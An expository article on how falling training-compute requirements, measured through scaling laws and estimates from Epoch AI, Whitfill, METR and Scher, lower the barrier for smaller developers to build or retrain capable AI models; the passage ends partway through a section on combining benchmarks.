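# How falling training-compute requirements lower the barrier to retraining AI models

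## Why does improving an AI system take so much computation?

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights bit by bit as it works through examples. Training the most capable systems occupies thousands of specialised chips for months; Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the figure for a state-of-the-art system at about three months. Developers who wanted a substantially better system have usually had to repeat the whole process with more data and more chips. Yet the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, by several times a year according to the estimates that Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, has gathered. The speed of that fall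 affects who can afford to build a capable model and whether anyone else would notice them doing it.

### Self-improvement without retraining

Early writers on machine self-improvement imagined a process that took less computation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1966) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument does not depend on how the machine designs them. Good expected the first such machine to rely on artificial neural circuitry on a vast scale, and a few years earlier Good (1962) had imagined a machine that might improve itself simply by becoming larger.

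The version in which a program edits itself owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) used the name "seed AI" for a system "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Once such a system improves one of its components, it is partly the author of that component, so whenever it becomes more intelligent, it can try to improve the component again. In Yudkowsky's account, the system at first does no more than an optimising compiler, which makes code run faster without changing what the code does. Later it can replace one algorithm with another that serves the same purpose, then invent and test new algorithms, and eventually trace how its concept of intelligence connects to its own source code. He expected human programmers to do nearly all of the useful work in the early stages.

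Yudkowsky's blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) assumed that hardware had already advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to make computers think, so the right program might produce a sudden jump in capability on existing machines. More chips would help, and in 2002 he had listed the ability to use added hardware as one of an AI's advantages. But the edits themselves would take almost no computation, because a program that rewrites one of its functions can run the new version seconds later.

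A commenter called luzr objected under the same post, suspecting that the working code of a real AI would be small and already well optimised, while its "mind" would be a vast number of coefficients and connections that the AI might hardly be able to reorganise. Luzr offered no evidence for this guess, but it describes today's language models rather well. The code that defines and trains such a model is short enough for one engineer to read. The model's abilities in French or chemistry are stored in its weights, of which GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Researchers can alter some narrow facts or habits by changing weights directly, but nobody has a procedure for finding the weights responsible for chemistry and improving them. Neural networks are likewise expected to have a harder time improving themselves than systems built for the purpose, according to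 the article on recursive self-improvement at the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research.

Editing the readable part of an AI system does not avoid the need for training. If a researcher or an AI finds a better way to arrange the network, the existing weights will be mostly useless because they were trained for the old arrangement. Benefiting from the idea therefore takes another training run. Another commenter replied to luzr that, for an AI, building a new AI and improving itself are pretty much the same thing. That seems right about the end result, but it is wrong about the computation required for neural networks, because the new AI has to be trained.

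Some kinds of improvement don't need this much computation. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, sorts them by what they change. Its categories include weights that adapt while the model is in use and the "harness", the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A harness is readable code, and an AI that rewrites its own harness comes closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than anything else in current practice. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, told Axios in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that the company is also exploring whether models can keep learning after training ends. However, large jumps in general ability have so far come mainly from new training runs.

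### What a training run consists of

Researchers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used in the final run that produces a model, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts.

The run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one), compares the prediction with the real token, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Each token costs about six operations per weight: two to make the prediction and roughly four to work out the adjustments. A usable estimate of pretraining compute is therefore

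FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to do that. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) identify GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

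After pretraining, developers train the model further towards useful behaviour and reasoning, for example on sample answers, human ratings, or problems whose solutions a computer can check. This post-training starts from the pretrained weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term *post-training enhancements* more broadly, to include better prompts and access to tools, which may involve no training. Developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes, which leaves a gap in nearly every estimate of AI progress.

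Why do developers need such enormous numbers of operations? Part of the answer lies in the estimate above, where every token touches every weight. The rest lies in how slowly performance responds to compute. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its training compute. For language models the usual measure of performance is the loss, a penalty for bad predictions, and a common form of the law is a power law:

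loss = k × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and k and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, halving the loss would take 2¹⁰ times the compute, about a thousandfold. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues separate performance, a hard metric such as loss, from capabilities, the problems that a model can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, whereas some capabilities, three-digit addition among them, appear over a fairly narrow range of it.

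The compute barrier that results from these facts is the amount of computation, and therefore of chips, money, power and time, needed to train a model to a given capability. Anyone who wants that capability must supply these resources unless they can get a copy of a finished model.

### Efficiency gains and effective compute

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as training methods improve. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, each training method traces a rising curve. A better method, such as a more careful filter on the training data, shifts the curve left, so the same capability takes less compute. The efficiency gain is the size of this shift. If a capability took 10²⁴ FLOP under the old method and takes 2 × 10²³ under the new one, the gain is 5×. Cheaper or faster chips don't count toward the gain, because they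 change the price of a FLOP but not the number of FLOP needed.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen starting date. It measures how much compute the methods of that date would have needed to do as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training compute for notable frontier runs grows about 4.5× a year and pretraining efficiency about 3× a year, so effective compute grows about 13.5× a year. It also estimates that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, from four years earlier, though only part of that increase came from more actual computation.

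Yearly factors are hard to picture, and a halving time is often easier. If the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, then after m months it has fallen by g^(m/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for m gives

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

If the training-compute requirement falls 3× a year, it halves every 7.6 months. At 10× a year, it halves every 3.6 months. Halving time depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor, so estimates as different as 10× and 30× a year imply halving times only about a month apart. The difference compounds, however, and after three years the requirement has fallen 1,000-fold at 10× a year and 27,000-fold at 30×.

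Epoch AI points out that the new curve need not run parallel to the old one, so the graph is a simplification. A scale-dependent improvement is a change in method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the run, so it makes the curve steeper as well as moving it left. A statement such as "training became three times as efficient" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the scale.

### Who gains from a gain

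Pilz, Heim and Brown's paper centers on two consequences of efficiency gains. Over time, a given level of performance takes less investment, which they call the access effect, and a given investment yields more performance, which they call the performance effect. On the graph, the access effect is the horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one, and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

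Their "compute efficiency" differs slightly from the efficiency gain above because it measures investment in dollars. It combines a function that converts dollars into FLOP, which improves as chips get cheaper, with one that converts FLOP into performance, which improves with algorithms. Their figures allow a rough check. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost about $5, a 200-fold drop. Algorithms for that task halved the compute requirement about every nine months, which over four years comes to a factor of 40. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which adds another factor of 4. Together these give a 160-fold drop, close to the observed one, and most of it comes from the algorithms.

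Pilz and colleagues illustrate how the effects differ across developers by following three of them towards a "Capability X": a large investor at the frontier, a secondary company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. The large investor gets there first. Further efficiency gains let the company reach it, and then the individual or small group, by which time the large investor has moved on to something better. If compute budgets stay fixed and everyone has the same methods, a developer with budget B reaches a capability that now requires C after ln(C/B) / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If a capability requires 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls 3× a year, a company that can use 10²⁴ FLOP waits about two years, and a group that can use 10²² waits a little over six. At 10× a year, the waits shrink to one year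 and three years.

Neither condition holds for real developers, and Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens when each fails. Leading developers have raised their budgets much faster than anyone else, which widens their lead. New methods also reach some developers later than others. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023, so a small developer may be working with older and less efficient techniques. Performance ceilings have the opposite effect. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which better methods helped the leaders little but helped everyone behind them a good deal. When a developer releases a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, others can use the model without doing the training run themselves.

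Pilz and colleagues draw a single curve of capability against compute that shifts for all developers, but catch-up progress and frontier progress can happen at different rates. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the best capability attainable with a given compute budget. One number would describe both if every new method shifted the curve left by the same factor at every scale. Scale-dependent improvements can favor frontier progress, since they may help a run of 10²⁶ FLOP a lot and a run of 10²³ FLOP hardly at all. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, favors catch-up progress. It reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but someone has to build the more capable model first.

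Catch-up progress determines who can retrain. A university group with 10²³ FLOP to spend gains nothing from a method that helps only in the largest runs. It needs the requirement for some existing capability to fall to 10²³ FLOP, and the catch-up rate determines when that will happen. The leading developer already has that capability, so a more efficient way to rebuild it mostly saves money. How far the leader can go depends on frontier progress and on how many chips it can add to its largest run. If catch-up is much faster than frontier progress, many developers will be close behind a few leaders who are themselves advancing slowly. Most published rates track the falling compute needed to reach old benchmark scores, so they are closer to measurements of catch-up. A catch-up rate of 10× a year would not by itself show that better algorithms had increased the leaders' effective compute tenfold.

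## How is the fall in required compute measured, and how fast was it up to 2023?

Early attempts to measure how much better algorithms reduce the computation needed to solve a problem had little to do with neural networks. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records for chess and Go programs, physics simulations, number factoring, logic and optimisation solvers, and some machine learning, and concluded that in many of these areas the gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

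### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Machine learning was awkward to compare in this way because researchers usually reported higher scores without separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, got around this by fixing the score. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet. They then trained a series of later designs from scratch, mostly from public code, and noted the point at which each one first did as well as AlexNet. The compute for each design is

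FLOP = operations per image × images per pass through the training set × number of passes.

By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. The 2019 record holder, EfficientNet-b0, saved compute mainly by needing 22 times fewer passes through the photographs. Each pass also took half as many operations.

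The factor of 44 depends on choices that look minor. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over its training data but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the later models' weight adjustments shrink during training, which alone often raised a model's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. For matching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier, the halving time was 17 months, very close to the AlexNet figure. In machine translation it was about six months, as a 2017 system matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute.

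This method also counts progress only after someone has reached the target score. The 44× therefore excludes the advances that made AlexNet possible, although matching it with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown give the example of Go, where scaling up an earlier game-playing method could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute, or more, to reach the level of DeepMind's AlphaGo. They therefore expected their figure, a catch-up rate, to underestimate overall algorithmic progress.

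### Fitting a curve instead of choosing a score

The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the target score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the halving time for several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only the model's single best guess. The compute requirement halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months at 80%, and every 0.67 months (about three weeks) at 88%. An easy target makes algorithms look less important because early models can reach it with a bit more compute. If the target is near the best score anyone has achieved, early designs might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to newer methods.

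Erdil and Besiroglu avoided picking a target by fitting one formula to 124 published ImageNet models at once. Their formula predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, the size of its training set and its year of publication. Compute and year enter it together as

effective compute (in logarithms) = a + b × year + c × log(compute),

where a, b and c are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Suppose two models used the same compute but one came out a year later and did better. The constant b captures that yearly improvement, and c captures how much a model gains from more compute. Dividing b by c converts a year of better methods into the extra compute that would have done the same job, and the halving time in years is ln 2 × c / b. Their best-fitting values were b = 0.159 and c = 0.154, which give about eight months. Averaging over many resampled versions of the data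 gave nine months, the rate used earlier to check the falling price of an ImageNet classifier.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 25 months, or from about 10× a year down to 1.4×. The fit was also unstable, with quite different sets of constants sometimes matching the data about equally well. The formula has a single yearly constant, so it assumes a steady rate of improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because 124 models were too few to show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

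### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, and their estimate of about 3× a year became the standard figure. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from some 200 papers and added 25 evaluations of their own. For about 231 models, they had all the data the method needs: the publication date, the number of parameters (weights), the size of the training set, and the loss on at least one of three standard tests. Two of the tests, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third, the Penn Treebank, is an older collection of English text.

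They began with a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law. It replaces the single compute term of the simple power law with separate terms for the model's size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word. The two fractions shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

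The researchers then let each parameter and each token become more useful over time. If t is the number of years since a starting date, a model with N parameters performs as if it had N × e^(g_N × t) of them, and a dataset of D tokens counts as D × e^(g_D × t). The rates g_N and g_D stand for better methods. Putting these effective quantities into the law gives

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t),

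where α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D. This is the augmented scaling law. Fitting it to the data yields α, β, α_year and β_year, from which the rates follow by division: g_N = α_year / α and g_D = β_year / β.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, as in the estimate for GPT-3, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates, and the halving time is

ln 2 / (g_N + g_D).

The constants Ho and colleagues published give the halving time. For parameters, 0.004 / 0.068 gives a rate of 0.06 a year. For data, 0.036 / 0.040 gives 0.90. The rates add up to 0.96, so the halving time is ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues reported a median of 8.4 months over many resampled versions of the data, which they rounded to eight. Compute requirements fall 2.7× a year if they halve every 8.4 months and 2.8× if they halve every eight, so "3× a year" is rounded up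 slightly.

In this calculation, almost all of the gain appears as better use of data, but the fit is too uncertain to support that attribution. Neither yearly constant was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When the researchers resampled the data, a higher α_year came with a lower β_year, and only the combined rate stayed reliably positive. The method also does not separate better training techniques from cleaner training text, because both lower the number of tokens a model needs.

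Ho and colleagues checked whether their answer depended on the choice of formula. They compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the rest and predicting the missing result. Their preferred version drops E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data, and gives each test its own A and B. It explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. As a simpler check, they found later models that matched an older one and calculated how much less compute the later models used. The halving time was 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher, three language models from 2019 to 2021. These comparisons rest on few models, but they don't use the scaling law, and their results fall on either side of eight months.

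Extending the rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute. No pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues doubted that applying every modern technique could make a tiny model perform as well as a very large one. Many of those techniques help only in large training runs. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and data and 5 to 40% to better algorithms.

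### How wide the uncertainty is

The central estimate of the halving time has stayed at about eight months since the paper was first posted online in March 2024, but the range around it has widened. The last column below shows how long the requirement would take to fall a thousandfold, or ten halvings.

| Version | Interval | Halving time | Fall per year | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
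| Ho and colleagues, first version | 95% | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 6.3× to 1.8× | 3.7 to 12 years |
| Ho and colleagues, published version | 90% | 2 to 22 months | 64× to 1.5× | 1.7 to 18 years |

The published 90% interval, a halving time of 2 to 22 months, is much wider than the earlier 95% interval, although a 90% interval for the same estimate should be narrower. The researchers had therefore become much less certain. A later table from Epoch AI lists the rate as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. This is the published interval in different units, since halving every 2 months gives a 64× fall over a year and halving every 22 months gives a 1.5× fall. One of the two labels, 90% or 95%, is probably a mistake.

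According to a note to Epoch's table, the researchers recalculated the interval with updated data, which widened it but left the central estimate unchanged. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, had also found a bug in their code, but fixing it barely changed the numbers. A wider range had already appeared in the first version, where Ho and colleagues pooled the ten formulas that predicted best and got a halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The narrower interval reflected uncertainty about the constants in one formula and left out most of the uncertainty about which formula to use.

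Eight months is a reasonable central figure, but the 2012–2023 data alone don't rule out either end of the published range.

### Whitfill's objection

All of these intervals assume that the formula has the right shape, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that it doesn't. In the augmented scaling law, the quality of a developer's methods depends only on the date. Taken literally, this means that every laboratory has equally good algorithms and data on any given day. Whitfill pointed out that Anthropic then couldn't have better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI better ones than a university.

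Random differences between laboratories would only add noise, but differences related to how much data and compute each laboratory uses would bias the estimate. Such a relationship can arise because developers decide how far to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit would attribute gains from better methods to data. β would then be too high, and the rate, β_year / β, would be too low. The error can also go the other way. A laboratory with better methods might match its rivals using less data and see no reason to scale further, which would make β too low and the rate too high.

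Whitfill ran a simulation using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, with the true rate set at 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% a year when data size and hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He cautioned that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

The factor of nine comes from a comparison with experiments. Experiments that train models of different sizes with one fixed method avoid hidden differences in skill, and they put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated about 0.04. Putting 0.37 in the denominator makes the logarithmic rate about nine times lower, so an eight-month halving time becomes six years and a fall of about 2.8× a year becomes 1.12×. If that were right, better methods would hardly lower the compute barrier on the timescales that matter to policy.

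Whitfill called this "very much a first-pass argument", and there are other explanations for the gap. About 80% of the models with known compute in Ho and colleagues' dataset used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In that range, the Chinchilla law and an older, flatter scaling law have similar slopes, so the data could easily fit either. The experimental exponent also describes only the part of the loss above the floor E, whereas the preferred formula has no floor. Ho and colleagues found similar exponents after putting E back, although their data only weakly constrain its value.

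A six-year halving time is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons. At that rate, the compute needed for GPT-2's performance would have fallen only about 1.6× over four years, but even the slowest of the three comparisons implies that it fell about ninefold. Hernandez and Brown, who ran most of their models themselves and so depended less on each laboratory's choice of budget, found a 16-month halving time for images. Whitfill's objection is a strong reason to distrust the precise rate, and the true rate could be lower or higher, but the full ninefold correction seems unlikely.

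Anson Ho, the lead author of the language-model paper, accepted much of the criticism. Writing later for Epoch AI, he agreed that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is clearly false and called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought that software progress of several times a year was likely, because different methods kept producing rates of that order. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods use records of models that developers chose to build and can share the bias that Whitfill described. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, he suggested finding an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing how good their methods were.

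### What perplexity measures

Ho and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 17 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 17 candidates. Perplexities were roughly 16 to 19 for the models they compared with GPT-2 and roughly 6 to 10 for those in the Gopher comparison. A year of better pretraining methods lowered perplexity by about 10%.

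Perplexity is useful for this purpose because papers have reported it for many years, so researchers can use it to compare the recurrent networks of 2012 with the models of 2023. They can also relate it directly to a scaling law. Perplexity reflects many abilities at once, since predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article draws on grammar, facts and some understanding of the preceding text.

But perplexity is an average over every token, and most tokens are routine. In a worked calculation, the digit that decides whether the answer is right counts no more than the word "the", so a model can improve a lot at arithmetic or programming while its average moves only slightly. Many useful tasks also involve long chains of steps in which one mistake ruins the result, and perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can complete such a chain because it scores predictions one word at a time. Perplexity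 on Wikipedia articles also gives little evidence of whether a model can write working code.

The estimate also depends on test conditions. Models predict better when they can see more of the preceding text, and the amount they can see has grown. Ho and colleagues estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from this growth could be 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether it counts as progress depends partly on the definition. They also checked whether differences in how models split text into tokens had distorted the result, and the halving time barely changed, at 8.0 months.

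The largest omission from the 2024 estimate is post-training, which it excludes by design and which may not improve a model's predictions of Wikipedia at all. The compute needed for a useful ability could therefore have fallen faster than the compute needed to reach a given perplexity.

### An estimate from task length

A later estimate replaces perplexity with something closer to practical work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from the fact that time horizons had grown steadily since 2019 while training compute was also growing. Their formula is

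growth from algorithms = (growth of time horizon / γ) − growth of training compute,

with every growth rate in logarithms. The constant γ, about 0.45, is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and the methods stay the same. It plays the same part as the exponent β in Whitfill's criticism. Here, however, the researchers estimated it by comparing small and large models within the same family, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same methods and data. Differences in skill between laboratories therefore have much less chance to distort γ.

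Rough inputs show how the formula works. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a natural-log growth rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62. Training compute grew about 4.5× a year, a rate of 1.50, and subtracting that leaves 1.12, or about 3× a year. Whitfill and colleagues used compute estimates for the models in METR's sample and got 1.265, or about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×.

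The estimate includes any gains in time horizon from post-training, and it is close to the figure based on perplexity. This is the best reason to think that the factor-of-nine correction is too large, given that one of the researchers proposed both. But the estimate's interval is nearly as wide as the published one for perplexity, and its sample runs past 2023, so it mixes progress up to that year with the faster rates that other researchers have since reported. The result also depends heavily on γ, which comes from only two model families. With the rough inputs above, lowering γ from 0.454 to 0.35 would raise the answer from 3× to 6.6× a year. Time horizons in those families did level off somewhat among the largest models, though adjusting for the models' ratios of data to parameters reduced this flattening.

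## How fast has the requirement fallen since 2023?

Estimates for the years up to 2023 are mostly based on perplexity, while those for later years use benchmark scores. Most of the later estimates are well above 3× a year, and they differ from one another by a factor of ten or more.

### Following the cheapest model at each score

The simplest way to measure catch-up progress is to pick a test score and track the least training compute used to reach it. Of the models that reached the score, this method keeps the first one released and each later one that used less compute than all the earlier ones. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute against release date, which requires no scaling law. If the line drops by s powers of ten a year, the requirement is falling by a factor of 10^s a year.

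Aaron Scher applied this direct method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting a few entries he believed were wrong, and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. The index averaged ten widely used tests at the time. He kept only the roughly 80 models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rated "Confident" or "Likely", and repeated the procedure at every fifth point of the index. The weights in the table are his own judgement of how much each level should count.

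| Score level | Models on the line | Period covered | Weight | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 5 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 5 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 9 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 8 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 8 | 26× |
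| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 8 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 8 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 0 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 0 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 0 | 6× |

The weighted mean slope is 1.76 powers of ten a year, so the compute requirement falls 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×. At that rate it halves about every two months. The median slope gives a fall of 16× a year, which halves the requirement about every three months.

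Most of the gap between the two averages comes from the row for level 45. Without it, the weighted mean falls from 57× to about 25×. The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, but training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. The lowest figure, 2× at level 50, is no more reliable, because it comes from two models released five weeks apart. The remaining levels range from 6× to 210×, and the median summarizes them better than the mean.

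A single model can also change the slope of the longer lines. Scher removed the models on each line one at a time and recalculated the slope. At level 10, which has only three models, removing one lowered the rate to 1.15× a year, and removing another raised it to about ten million×. At level 25, removing one model could lower the rate from 210× to 50× a year.

Errors and gaps in the data push the rate up. If Epoch AI underestimates a model's compute, the model looks like a breakthrough and goes on the line, whereas an overestimate usually keeps a model off it. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because of a couple of such underestimates. The data also lack weaker models from before 2023, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model on the lines for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed level 5 with a score of 8.3, but it had no compute estimate.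 The lowest lines therefore start too high and fall too steeply.

The choice of tests also matters. The index leans towards recent benchmarks, including software tool-use tasks that hardly anyone was training models for in 2023. Older models score badly on these benchmarks, so later models seem to have matched them with very little compute. Scher accepted this as the right comparison for someone who wants to know how little compute a developer would need to build a model for the tasks that will matter next year. It suits this section less well, because the aim here is to follow one fixed capability over time.

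Scher also tried other selections of the data. The median was 13× and the weighted mean 47× with only the "Confident" estimates, and 70× and 55× with every model that had any compute estimate. Some scores for older models were the index's own estimates rather than test results, and a commenter pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how the company had made them. Starting the analysis in July 2024 avoids most of these scores and gives a median of 17×.

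As a further check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 10% added for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-eleventh as much, and beat the older model when allowed to reason at length before answering. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall about 47× a year.

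The newer model costs more to run, which offsets some of this saving. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that this cost $38 rather than $3.40. But the two base models, the versions before post-training, scored about the same on a separate set of tests, so most of the elevenfold saving in pretraining looks real.

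### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, first objected that two models were heavily influencing Scher's results. Meta and xAI are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute to train Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, so later developers could match those models with relatively little compute. Shah thought there should be separate estimates for catching up with these two models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a combined estimate wouldn't accurately describe either case.

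Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. He also noted that levels 30, 35 and 40 give 16× to 26×, although neither model is on those lines. Shah agreed that his claim had been wrong, but he still thought the drop was large for removing what was really a single influential model, Grok 3. He also noticed that EXAONE 4.0, which has only 1.2 billion parameters, had a large influence on the result at level 25, and he could not explain its score.

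Shah's second objection was to the method. The direct method can't produce a rate below 1× a year, because each model on the line must use less compute than the last. Even with the "Confident" compute estimates, its results ranged from 1.15× to more than 19,000×. With Grok 4 included, one level gave more than 10¹⁶×. Scher replied that he didn't trust any particular number either, but he found the results persuasive because even the lower ones were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed, which covered only pretraining. He estimated overall catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He did not go higher partly because the price of running models had fallen more slowly.

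They disagreed more about reasoning training. Shah argued that it makes catch-up progress look faster than it is, because a model that reasons at length scores higher by using more computation on each run. Scher answered that running costs are usually small compared with what a malicious group could spend, and cited an experiment in which a language model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah thought this comparison didn't help because today's models are too far from causing catastrophes, and that running costs matter for the economically useful tasks these models can already do.

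Which of them is right depends on the user. Extra tokens are expensive for a company with millions of customers but add little cost for a group that needs a few hundred good answers. Scher's choice to leave out running costs is reasonable for the narrower question of who can afford the training run, as long as the result isn't read as a fall in total cost.

Shah also suspected that developers tune newer models to well-known benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. He still agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress.

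### Putting all the models on one scale

A benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models reach nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and Shah was one of the researchers. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

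where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

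To separate better methods from more compute, they assumed that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The constant k is how much capability a model gains from more compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Improving the methods by Δb in a year raises capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(Δb / k), so the compute requirement falls by that factor, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula.

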